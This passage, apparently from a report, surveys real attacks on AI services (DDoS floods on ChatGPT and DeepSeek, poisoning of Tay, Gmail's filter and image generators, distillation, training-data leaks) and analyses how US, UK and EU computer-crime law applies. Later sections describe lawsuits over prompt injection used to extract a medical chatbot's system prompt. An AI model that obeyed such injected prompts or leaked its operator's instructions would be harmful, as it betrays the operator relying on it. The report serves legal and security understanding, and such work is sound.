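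Li and colleagues reported the attack to all the providers on 10 October 2025. They also tested two defences on a larger server, with eight specialised processors and a 70-billion-parameter model. A program that looked for repetitive output delayed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts. The second defence, which gave each request a turn of 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue, worked better. It kept the service running under attack from one user, but it slowed legitimate users' requests for long answers, and several attackers working together could still fill the queue.

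## Records of real attacks

Outside research, flooding an AI service with traffic is still the best-documented way to stop it without breaking into it. Attackers have also tried to poison deployed models, but the records seldom show how much harm they did. There is no publicly confirmed case of a thief recovering personal training data by querying a commercial model.

### The floods that hit ChatGPT

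ChatGPT failed repeatedly over three days in November 2023. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* describes partial outages of about two and a half hours on 7 November and a major outage the next morning, which OpenAI fixed in just under two hours. More trouble began around midday. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), covers 25 hours and 18 minutes, though the service was down for only part of that time. Nearly eight hours into the incident, OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the attack disabled services for several hours.

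OpenAI did not recognise the attack at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested that interest in its new services was higher than the company had expected. According to The Stack, OpenAI's engineers had mistaken a rush of real users for a DDoS attack when ChatGPT launched.

A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the group also claimed an outage of about 40 minutes that December, while it was still going on. The November claim is unusually well supported. In *Affidavit* (2024), FBI agent Peterson stated under oath that the group had attacked OpenAI in November 2023 and had threatened to continue unless the company changed its chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research. Peterson had obtained the group's logs and matched many of its public claims to attacks in them,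 though the affidavit doesn't specify whether the attack on OpenAI was one of these. US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* lists ChatGPT among the victims that prosecutors named.

The group also rented out its attack tool, advertising up to 100 attacks a day for $150. The logs recorded more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Customers needed no knowledge of machine learning and, unlike someone who plants poisoned web pages, could choose the target and time of an attack.

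### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app quickly reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. On 27 January the company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations. Existing users could still log in, and SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) notes that the service never went completely offline.

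DeepSeek did not say what kind of attack it was. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) gives details from NSFocus, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks. NSFocus detected three waves against DeepSeek's API on 25, 26 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, and two against the chat service on 20 and 25 January, lasting an hour on average. When DeepSeek changed its IP address on 28 January, the attackers targeted the new one, which NSFocus took as a sign of a professional team.

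*DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dates the first attacks to 3 or 4 January and draws attention to the American addresses among the sources. NSFocus also put the United States first, with 20% of the attacking infrastructure, ahead of Britain with 17% and Australia with 9%. But these figures are weak evidence of who was responsible, because the main method was reflection, in which an attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender. The servers then send their much larger replies to the victim, so the traffic appears to come from wherever the servers are.

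The effect of the attacks is also hard to separate from that of DeepSeek's sudden popularity. The disruption lasted several days, far longer than the waves NSFocus measured, and millions of new users were trying to sign up at the time.

### Attacks and outages in 2026

DDoS attacks have become more frequent across all industries. Cloudflare (2026), whose business includes blocking them, counted more than 8,200 an hour in the third quarter of 2026, over twice the 3,780 an hour that IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* (2025) gives for the same quarter of 2025. Cloudflare (2025) also saw hostile web traffic against a sample of leading AI companies rise by as much as 347% month on month in September 2025. More hostile traffic doesn't necessarily mean more outages, because Cloudflare tries to block it.

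AI services failed more often in 2026, but mostly from causes other than attacks or from causes that haven't been made public. The network-testing company Ookla studied 471 days of problem reports from American users and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of reports (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, partly because it received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which kept its median low and made the threshold easy to pass later. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) links Claude's high-report days to surges in demand, new model releases and an unstable platform.

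ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, but the three companies identified no common cause, such as a coordinated attack, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. DeepSeek's longest outage lasted more than seven hours, and the company gave no reason for it, according to Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage*.

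There is no well-documented case of an attacker outside research stopping a commercial model with inputs that take a lot of computation to process. Criminals have run up large bills on language models, but through ordinary hacking. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen passwords and keys to run models on other people's cloud accounts, a practice it named "LLMjacking". Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Thieves who used up the account's quota would also prevent its owner from using the models.

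### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous example of users corrupting a deployed system. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its conversations and launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

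Poisoning may explain only part of the harm. Tay would repeat a message when a user told it to, and some of its worst posts came from this feature, which required no learning. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how many of the others resulted from what Tay had learned. Still, Tay fits the 2018 claim better than any other public case. People with only Twitter accounts put it out of service by talking to it, and it never properly returned. It was still working when Microsoft switched it off because of what it was writing.

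Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attack emails in Nelson and colleagues' experiment, these messages carried false labels. The spammers presumably wanted to get their own messages through, not to make the filter useless. Bursztein didn't report that these attempts to poison the filter made it less accurate.

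In a third case, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool to make many altered versions of a single file and uploaded them to a service where security companies share samples. Some versions could not run, but security software still classified them as that ransomware. Companies train detectors on such samples, so the uploads could have distorted what the detectors learned. The public description doesn't establish who did it or whether any detector became worse.

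### Artists and activists against the crawlers

Many of the people now trying to poison AI models do it openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are hard for people to see, but they lead a model to associate a picture's caption with something else. An image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs, for instance, may draw cats when asked for a dog. Nightshade's creators, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), needed fewer than 100 altered images to corrupt a single prompt in laboratory tests on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

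The team released Nightshade in January 2024, and people downloaded it about 250,000 times in the first five days. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures reached a training set, and nobody has published a measurement of damage to a commercial image generator. Developers can also defend themselves with tools such as LightShed, a program researchers presented in 2025 that detected Nightshade's changes in 99.98% of test cases and could remove them.

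Other campaigns target text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement in August 2026 whose members want to feed future models misleading or corrupted material until people stop finding them useful. One project, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026 and asks website owners to link to faulty material, including code with subtle errors, for crawlers to collect. An older tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with nonsense.

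These campaigns face a harder task than planting a backdoor, because the activists want models to fail on ordinary requests. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data biased Graf and colleagues' small model. The same share for GPT-6 Astra would be at least ten billion tokens, or ten million pages of 1,000 tokens each. The pages would also have to pass the developer's filters. Code with subtle errors should pass more often than nonsense, because filters detect badly formed text but can't easily check whether a program works.

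A group of pro-Russian propaganda websites called the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with different questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on topics that few better sources covered.

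These effects were measured on deployed systems, but poisoning may not have caused them. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited the network's articles directly, which suggests that they found the articles by searching the web while answering. If so, an operator could fix the problem by blocking the sites, without retraining the model.

### Personal data in the wrong hands

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda came closest to exposing private training data to ordinary users. Its developer, Scatter Lab, withdrew it in January 2021, a few weeks after launch, when users found that its replies could include real people's names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people. But the chatbot chose its replies from a store of about 100 million real messages, so the leaks didn't depend on the model having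 memorised anything. The leaks were also accidental, and users discovered them while chatting.

Private conversations with AI systems have reached outsiders by simpler means. In the week DeepSeek announced the attacks on its services, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, and a thief who found it first could have copied complete conversations.

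Private records are probably a poor target for training-data extraction at present, because leaked databases are cheap and include people's names. This could change if companies train more models on private documents and keep the documents themselves secure.

### Copying what a model can do

Large-scale extraction through queries does happen, but the target is the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A few weeks later, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT. The News International's *ChatGPT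 under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic had similarly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account.

These are accusations by competitors and by a government with an interest in the matter. Distillation is a standard technique that developers use on their own models, and a company that is only a heavy customer can look like it is distilling a competitor's model. The number of accounts is better evidence of the scale of the querying than of how much the copied answers improved anyone's model.

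Distillation and training-data extraction both need only queries, but they take different things. Someone extracting data wants an existing record, such as a patient's phone number, and succeeds only if the output matches it. A distiller wants good answers to new questions, so an original solution to a maths problem is ideal, even if nothing like it was in the training data. Extraction can harm the people whose records the developer used, while distillation harms the developer.

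The same defence therefore won't stop both extraction and distillation. A model trained with strong differential privacy would reveal almost nothing about any one training record, but a rival could still copy its skills. Query limits hinder distillers more than extractors, because distillers need millions of answers, while an extractor may need only a few hundred. The two attacks can overlap. Barbero and colleagues, for example, trained one model on examples they had extracted from another.

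Distillation is still a real substitute for hacking. It lets an attacker copy a model without breaking into the developer's computers, though the copy is imperfect, while stealing the weights would give an exact one. Calo and colleagues did not include distillation in their paragraph on substitutes, but it now has the strongest evidence of use outside research of any machine learning attack.

### What incident databases contain

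Researchers usually look for attacks on AI systems in three public collections, but none of them reliably shows how often attacks happen. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, mainly from the press, and lists Tay as incident 6. Most of its entries concern other kinds of harm, such as fraud with faked voices or errors by automated systems, so its total is not a count of attacks on models.

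MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI with case studies. MITRE labels each case study as either a real incident or an exercise by researchers or security teams. Tay and the altered ransomware files are among the incidents. The total number of case studies is higher than the number of real attacks because it includes the exercises.

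The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors news reports with the help of AI. Its labels can be inconsistent, as in two entries on ChatGPT outages, neither of which describes an attack. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) classified an outage on 19 July, which drew over 250 complaints, as an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Six days later, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) concluded that a similar outage had caused no harm covered by the framework.

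Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a smaller collection of 32 security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combining published reports with cases they gathered themselves. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security practices, which suggests that attackers of AI systems often exploit the same weaknesses as attackers of other software.

### What firms report in surveys

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Interviewees named data poisoning as a concern more often than any other attack, and 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews covered concerns and preparations, so they don't show how often attacks happened. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about actual attacks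 for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), and only a small minority had experienced one.

More recent surveys give rates that are much higher and hard to reconcile:

| Survey | Sample | Share reporting a breach involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT decision-makers | 74% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 13% (another 8% did not know) |

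HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems and has a commercial interest in a high figure. IBM's sample excludes organisations without a breach, so the rate among all organisations should be lower than 13%. The bigger problem is that people could count a stolen password for a chatbot account, a flaw in a plug-in or a poisoned training set as a breach. Neither percentage can therefore be used to estimate how often attackers use poisoning or extraction.

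### Attacks nobody sees and outages nobody caused

The records probably miss some attacks. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, notes that a few hundred bad files can easily escape notice because training data are so large and varied. Extraction may leave even less to find, since the attacker's queries can resemble a customer's and no file goes missing. A DDoS attack is obvious to every user at once, so the public record would include more DDoS attacks even if the other attacks were equally common.

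Companies that detect an attack have reasons to keep quiet, and disclosure has mostly been voluntary. In HiddenLayer's survey, 45% of respondents said their company had chosen not to report an AI security incident for fear of damage to its reputation. DeepSeek never explained what had happened in one of the best-known attacks on an AI company, and almost all the available technical detail comes from NSFocus.

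Other errors make the count too high. On 18 November 2025 a Cloudflare failure lasting about three hours made ChatGPT and many other sites unreachable. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack by Aisuru, a large network of hijacked devices, but the cause was a configuration mistake in one of the company's own databases. Attackers also take credit for such failures. Anonymous Sudan posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage in March 2024 among its claims of successful attacks, but Peterson later heard from a third party that the cause was internal.

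Security companies can have a similar incentive. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Andriani (2026) questioned the official explanations for outages at Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation regulator in November 2026, and suggested that DDoS attacks had caused them. Andriani's company, MazeBolt, tests defences against such attacks. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press.

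### Whether the attacks are still academic

Calo and colleagues described most of these attacks as academic in March 2018. The Tay incident was already two years old, and spammers had just spent a winter trying to mislead Gmail, but the word "most" made the statement defensible at the time. Distillation is no longer merely academic, and thousands of artists and activists with no connection to a laboratory now attempt poisoning.

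Public records contain no confirmed theft of personal training data through queries, and no measured case of poisoned training data making a major commercial model useless. This absence is stronger evidence that such poisoning hasn't happened than that theft or backdoors haven't, because millions of customers would notice a useless model, while a thief's queries or a dormant backdoor could go undetected for years.

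## Whether the law treats these attacks as computer crime

In law, whether an attacker broke in matters more for stealing data than for stopping a system. In the United States, both can be crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, pick out the two offences most relevant to machine learning:

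1. Obtaining information: the offender intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from it.
2. Causing damage: the offender knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. The definition leaves out confidentiality. Someone who copies secrets and leaves everything working has done no obvious damage, so a prosecutor normally has to prove unauthorised access.

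Both offences apply to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue. Calo and colleagues explain that liability usually requires at least $5,000 in total damage, unless the attack injures someone, threatens public safety, or affects many computers, certain government computers or medical equipment. Repeat offenders can face up to 20 years in prison, and someone who commits the damage offence and knowingly or recklessly causes a death by doing so can be imprisoned for life.

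### How a flood of emails can damage a computer

In September 2009 the home builder Pulte Homes fired a construction worker. A labourers' union responded by bombarding Pulte's sales offices and three of its executives with thousands of calls and emails. The union hired an automatic dialling service and encouraged its members to send emails through the union's server. Customers couldn't get through by phone, and staff couldn't reach their work emails because Pulte's system limited the number of messages in an inbox. Pulte sued under the CFAA, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

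In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al*, Cook (2011) restored Pulte's damage claim, writing for a federal appeals court. She held that a transmission causes damage if it "diminishes a plaintiff's ability to use data or a system". Pulte had to show that the union acted with the conscious purpose of causing damage, but not that it fully understood what its emails would do.

Cook rejected Pulte's other claim, which required access without authorisation. Anyone could call or email the company without a password, so the union had permission to use its phone and email systems, just as anyone may visit an unprotected website. Pulte objected to the number of messages but did not claim that one or several would have been unauthorised.

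The ruling let the case continue but did not find the union liable. It still shows why the CFAA covers denial of service even when the attacker never gets into the system. Cook relied partly on two criminal convictions that other appeals courts had upheld. One defendant had sent thousands of emails to a single inbox, and the other had used radio signals to disrupt an emergency communication system.

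The same reasoning should apply to inputs that use a lot of computing resources if they slow the service for other people. Cook cited an earlier ruling that slow processing counts as impairment, and Wang and colleagues' attack on a server's memory made users of one model wait 98 seconds on average. The case is weaker if the server has spare capacity. Cook contrasted Pulte's claim with that of a woman who sued over unwanted text messages and lost because she didn't allege that they stopped her from sending or receiving anything. An operator that serves all its customers as usual but pays a larger computing bill might lose for the same reason. If a court did count the bill as a loss, the decoy web page described earlier, which cost $1,950 a day, would pass the $5,000 threshold on the third day.

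### When a permitted user goes too far

Someone who queries a chatbot through their own account has permission to use it, so the access offence applies only if they exceed that permission. Until 2021, American appeals courts disagreed about what this meant. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, four held that people could exceed their authorised access by using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one its terms of service prohibit. Three others, including those for New York and California, required the user to get past a technical barrier.

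*United States v. Kane*, a Nevada case, illustrates the narrower view. A gambler had discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. According to Calo and colleagues, the court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable under the CFAA, because he had not circumvented any security protocol. The ruling is unpublished, so it has limited weight as precedent.

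The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. By six votes to three, the Court held that this did not violate the CFAA. It ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his reason for using it didn't matter. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it declined to decide whether a contract or policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

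Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading. The table shows what they thought that reading would mean for attacks on a paid machine learning service. Except in the last two rows, the attacker is an ordinary customer who uses only the normal interface.

| Attack | Obtaining information | Causing damage |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | No offence | No offence |
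| Membership inference | No offence | No offence |
| Copying the model through queries | No offence | No offence |
| Poisoning | No offence | Offence |
| Tampering with a model that others download | Offence | Possible offence |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Offence | Offence |

On this analysis, an attacker who recovers training data through queries commits neither offence, because they bypass no barrier and leave the model unchanged. An attacker who poisons the model can be prosecuted for damaging it.

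These are predictions, and the ones about queries can be challenged in two ways. First, the service's terms might make the access unauthorized. The sample terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues used, based on Google's, prohibited reverse engineering and building databases from the service's content. Second, a federal court in Washington State held in 2000 that copying trade secrets could impair the integrity of a company's data, which would bring theft under the damage offence. That view is harder to defend since *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court said the CFAA's definition of damage focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files.

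An operator can also withdraw permission to use its system. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' accounts to send automated messages, violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A developer that catches a competitor distilling its model could send a similar letter and block the accounts. If the competitor then opened new accounts under false names, the developer would have a much stronger claim over the queries from those accounts than over the first ones.

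### Britain and the five million emails

After a British company dismissed David Lennon, a teenager, he used a mail-bombing program to send it about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 with unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, since every email adds data to the server that receives it. The first judge threw out the case in 2005, reasoning that an email server exists to receive emails, so the company had consented to each one.

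The High Court disagreed in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), holding that a company that runs an email server consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. Mr Justice Jack suggested asking how the company would have answered if Lennon had asked permission to start his program. The High Court sent the case back to the lower court, where Lennon pleaded guilty.

The High Court had largely closed the gap before Parliament changed the law later that year. The Police and Justice Act 2006 replaced the modification offence with a broader one, which covers any unauthorised act intended to impair a computer's operation, hinder access to programs or data, or impair the reliability of data. Recklessness is also enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The new wording suits attacks on machine learning because a prosecutor does not have to show that the attacker broke into a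 system. Inputs that take a lot of computation to process can impair a computer's operation, and poisoning can make data unreliable.

British law may also treat extraction more strictly than American law. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that permission to access some data doesn't cover other data of the same kind. The case concerned an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts but looked at others. A prosecutor could likewise argue that a customer's permission to query a model doesn't cover obtaining the records it was trained on.

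The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data, by any method, without the consent of the organisation that controls the data. This offence fits training-data extraction better than a hacking law does, but the only penalty is a fine.

### Access and interference in European law

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) is a Council of Europe treaty that the United States has also joined. It requires countries to outlaw three separate kinds of conduct:

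1. Illegal access, which means getting into all or part of a computer system without right.
2. Data interference, which means damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data without right.
3. System interference, which means seriously hindering a system's operation without right, by inputting or transmitting data or by interfering with data already there.

A DDoS attack counts as system interference, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the attacker gained access to the system. Sending inputs that take a lot of computation to process also counts if it seriously slows the service.

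Poisoning is harder to classify, because someone who only adds records to a dataset does not delete or alter the existing ones, and the treaty mentions "inputting" only in its definition of system interference. But the treaty's official explanatory report treats changes caused by inputting malicious code as data interference. By analogy, a prosecutor could argue that poisoned records alter the model's weights when the developer trains on them. This might be the only argument available for a backdoor that affects almost nobody, since it probably wouldn't count as seriously hindering the system.

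The European Union's Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish the same three offences. Its access offence is narrower than the Convention's basic version because states have to punish access only when the offender infringes a security measure. An attacker who extracts data by questioning a public chatbot may not infringe one. Member states can go further than the directive requires.

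### The teenagers and the credit-rating model

Calo and colleagues imagined several cases to test how the CFAA applies. In one, a start-up trains a model to judge people's creditworthiness and invites internet users to send in examples of behaviour and rate them from risky to risk-averse. Teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated risk-averse. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and later defaults.

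The start-up invited the contributions, so it can't easily complain of unauthorised access, but it has a better argument that the teenagers damaged its model. The pictures and ratings are information, and Calo and colleagues cite a ruling that what a person transmits need not be malicious in itself. *Pulte* also supports the damage argument, because Cook understood "integrity" to include soundness, and a model that takes skateboarding as a sign of caution is less sound than before. Pulte's phone lines were also open to the public, but that did not protect the union from the damage claim.

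For the defence, Calo and colleagues suggest that the teenagers were "just playing by the rules", however badly designed, like the gambler in *Kane*. But *Kane* was about access, so it doesn't directly answer a damage claim. The teenagers could argue more convincingly that the start-up had authorised the change. Unlike an email that disables an inbox, a rating that alters the model does what it is supposed to do. A prosecutor would also have trouble proving that a rating on such a subjective scale was false, although thousands of matching ratings would be good evidence of a plan.

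They would probably fail Mr Justice Jack's test, since the start-up would hardly have agreed to the plan if asked. In the United States, prosecutors might prefer to charge the borrower with fraud. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concludes that the CFAA plausibly covers some poisoning attacks, but only under certain interpretations of its wording, and that prosecutors are likely to add wire fraud charges. A fraud case would depend on whether the borrower deceived the lender to get money, and prosecutors would not need to show that anyone damaged a computer.

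If poisoning counts as damage whenever people deliberately feed a model bad examples, the offence is very broad. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider poisoning a violation on its face, and their standard example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. On that view, people who taught Tay to post abuse committed a federal offence by sending messages on Twitter. Calo and colleagues worried about this kind of prosecutorial overreach. They pointed out that a court that convicts someone of tricking a driverless car with an altered road sign may struggle to explain why wearing make-up to fool a facial recognition camera is legal.

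### The employee and the dosing model

In another hypothetical case, a European drug company trains a model on patient data to help doctors choose a dose, then releases it in the United States. An employee there with access to the model queries it systematically and reconstructs the training data, including personal information.

The argument for liability is that permission to ask about doses does not include permission to take patients' records. The company, which is subject to strict European privacy law, surely never meant to release those records. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the employee may use the model, but the training data are off limits.

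The employee's lawyer would reply that no gate separated the permitted answers from the forbidden ones. The employee didn't open a folder of training data. The model would have given any doctor the same answers to the same questions, and as Calo and colleagues put it, the employee "merely queried the model in surprising way". If the licence prohibited reverse engineering, the case would raise the question that *Van Buren* left open.

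Much could depend on how the employee recovered the data. When a language model reproduces a patient's record word for word, the record comes out of the computer. But in Fredrikson and colleagues' experiment on warfarin, the attacker only inferred a patient's probable gene and was often wrong. A guess made outside the computer is hard to describe as information obtained from it.

Where the model runs also matters. If the drug company runs it on its own servers, the employee is using the company's computer. If a hospital has downloaded it, the employee may be using only the hospital's computer, with the hospital's permission. The drug company would then have lost its patients' data without anyone accessing its computers.

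Neither version fits the damage offence, because the model works as before. The employee could still be liable for breach of contract or under privacy law.

### When OpenAI accused a newspaper of hacking

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. As evidence, it presented long passages from its articles that OpenAI's models had reproduced. In February 2024, OpenAI alleged in a court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said the person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer answered that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

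OpenAI made this accusation, which describes training-data extraction, when it asked the judge to dismiss some of the copyright claims. It did not sue under the CFAA, so the judge did not have to decide whether the prompts amounted to hacking. If it had, its complaint that the prompts violated its terms of use would have raised the question that the Supreme Court left open. In spring 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

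### OpenEvidence and its competitors

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2025 it brought three lawsuits against competitors, accusing them of using prompt injection to learn how its system worked. Prompt injection means giving a model text that leads it to disregard its operator's instructions. The target was mainly the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the operator gives the model. A system prompt isn't training data, but extracting either one raises the same legal question: whether someone who gets a secret by asking a model for it has accessed a computer unlawfully.

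The first suit, OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), named Pathway Medical and included a CFAA claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the service and then prompting the system to reveal its instructions. This is a poor test case because logging in with someone else's credentials is close to ordinary hacking, so OpenEvidence could have won without a court deciding whether the prompts alone were unlawful. Pathway disputed the CFAA claim in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

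Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 but planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By early November it had settled with the third company, Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

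In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence alleged that engineers had posed as doctors to get its system to reveal proprietary code (*Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*). Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025 and accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025). The companies have now settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026), so none of the three suits will produce a final judgment on whether prompt injection violates the CFAA.

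The suits also relied on trade secrets law, which protects valuable business information from people who acquire it by improper means. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) compares the alleged method to giving someone a truth drug, and notes that the Pathway case left the main issues unanswered, including whether a competitor can properly find out a secret by asking a chatbot its owner has made available. Trade secrets law could help a developer whose model reveals its business secrets, but it is little use to a patient whose record leaks.

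### Amazon v. Perplexity and the meaning of access

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

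In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from entering Amazon customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the customers had allowed it. The judge relied on the Power Ventures case, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the order.

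The appeals court found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not ask whether Perplexity had permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Access means "entering a computer system itself", and the CFAA applies to people who do so, not to their software. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook directly.

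The court decided only who was likely to win, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. It left open claims based on contract or other grounds, and said its answer might differ for a more independent agent or one whose developer communicated directly with the website's servers.

On this definition, anyone who sends queries straight to a chatbot's servers accesses them, and the remaining question is whether they have permission. Someone who puts poisoned text or a decoy problem that takes a lot of computation on their own web page never enters anyone else's computer, because the developer's crawler or the user's chatbot fetches the page.

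The damage offence doesn't require access, but the attacker must knowingly cause a transmission. A prosecutor could argue that people who publish a page for crawlers to collect are causing one, much like people who hide a virus in a download. Artists who use Nightshade could reply that they only altered their own pictures, and that the developer took those pictures without asking. But protesters who announce that they want to ruin AI models make it easy to prove that they intended to cause damage.

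The CFAA also punishes attempts. Calo and colleagues asked whether someone who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every car that passes. The same question arises when dozens of developers' crawlers visit a poisoned page and every filter discards it.

### The legal risk to researchers

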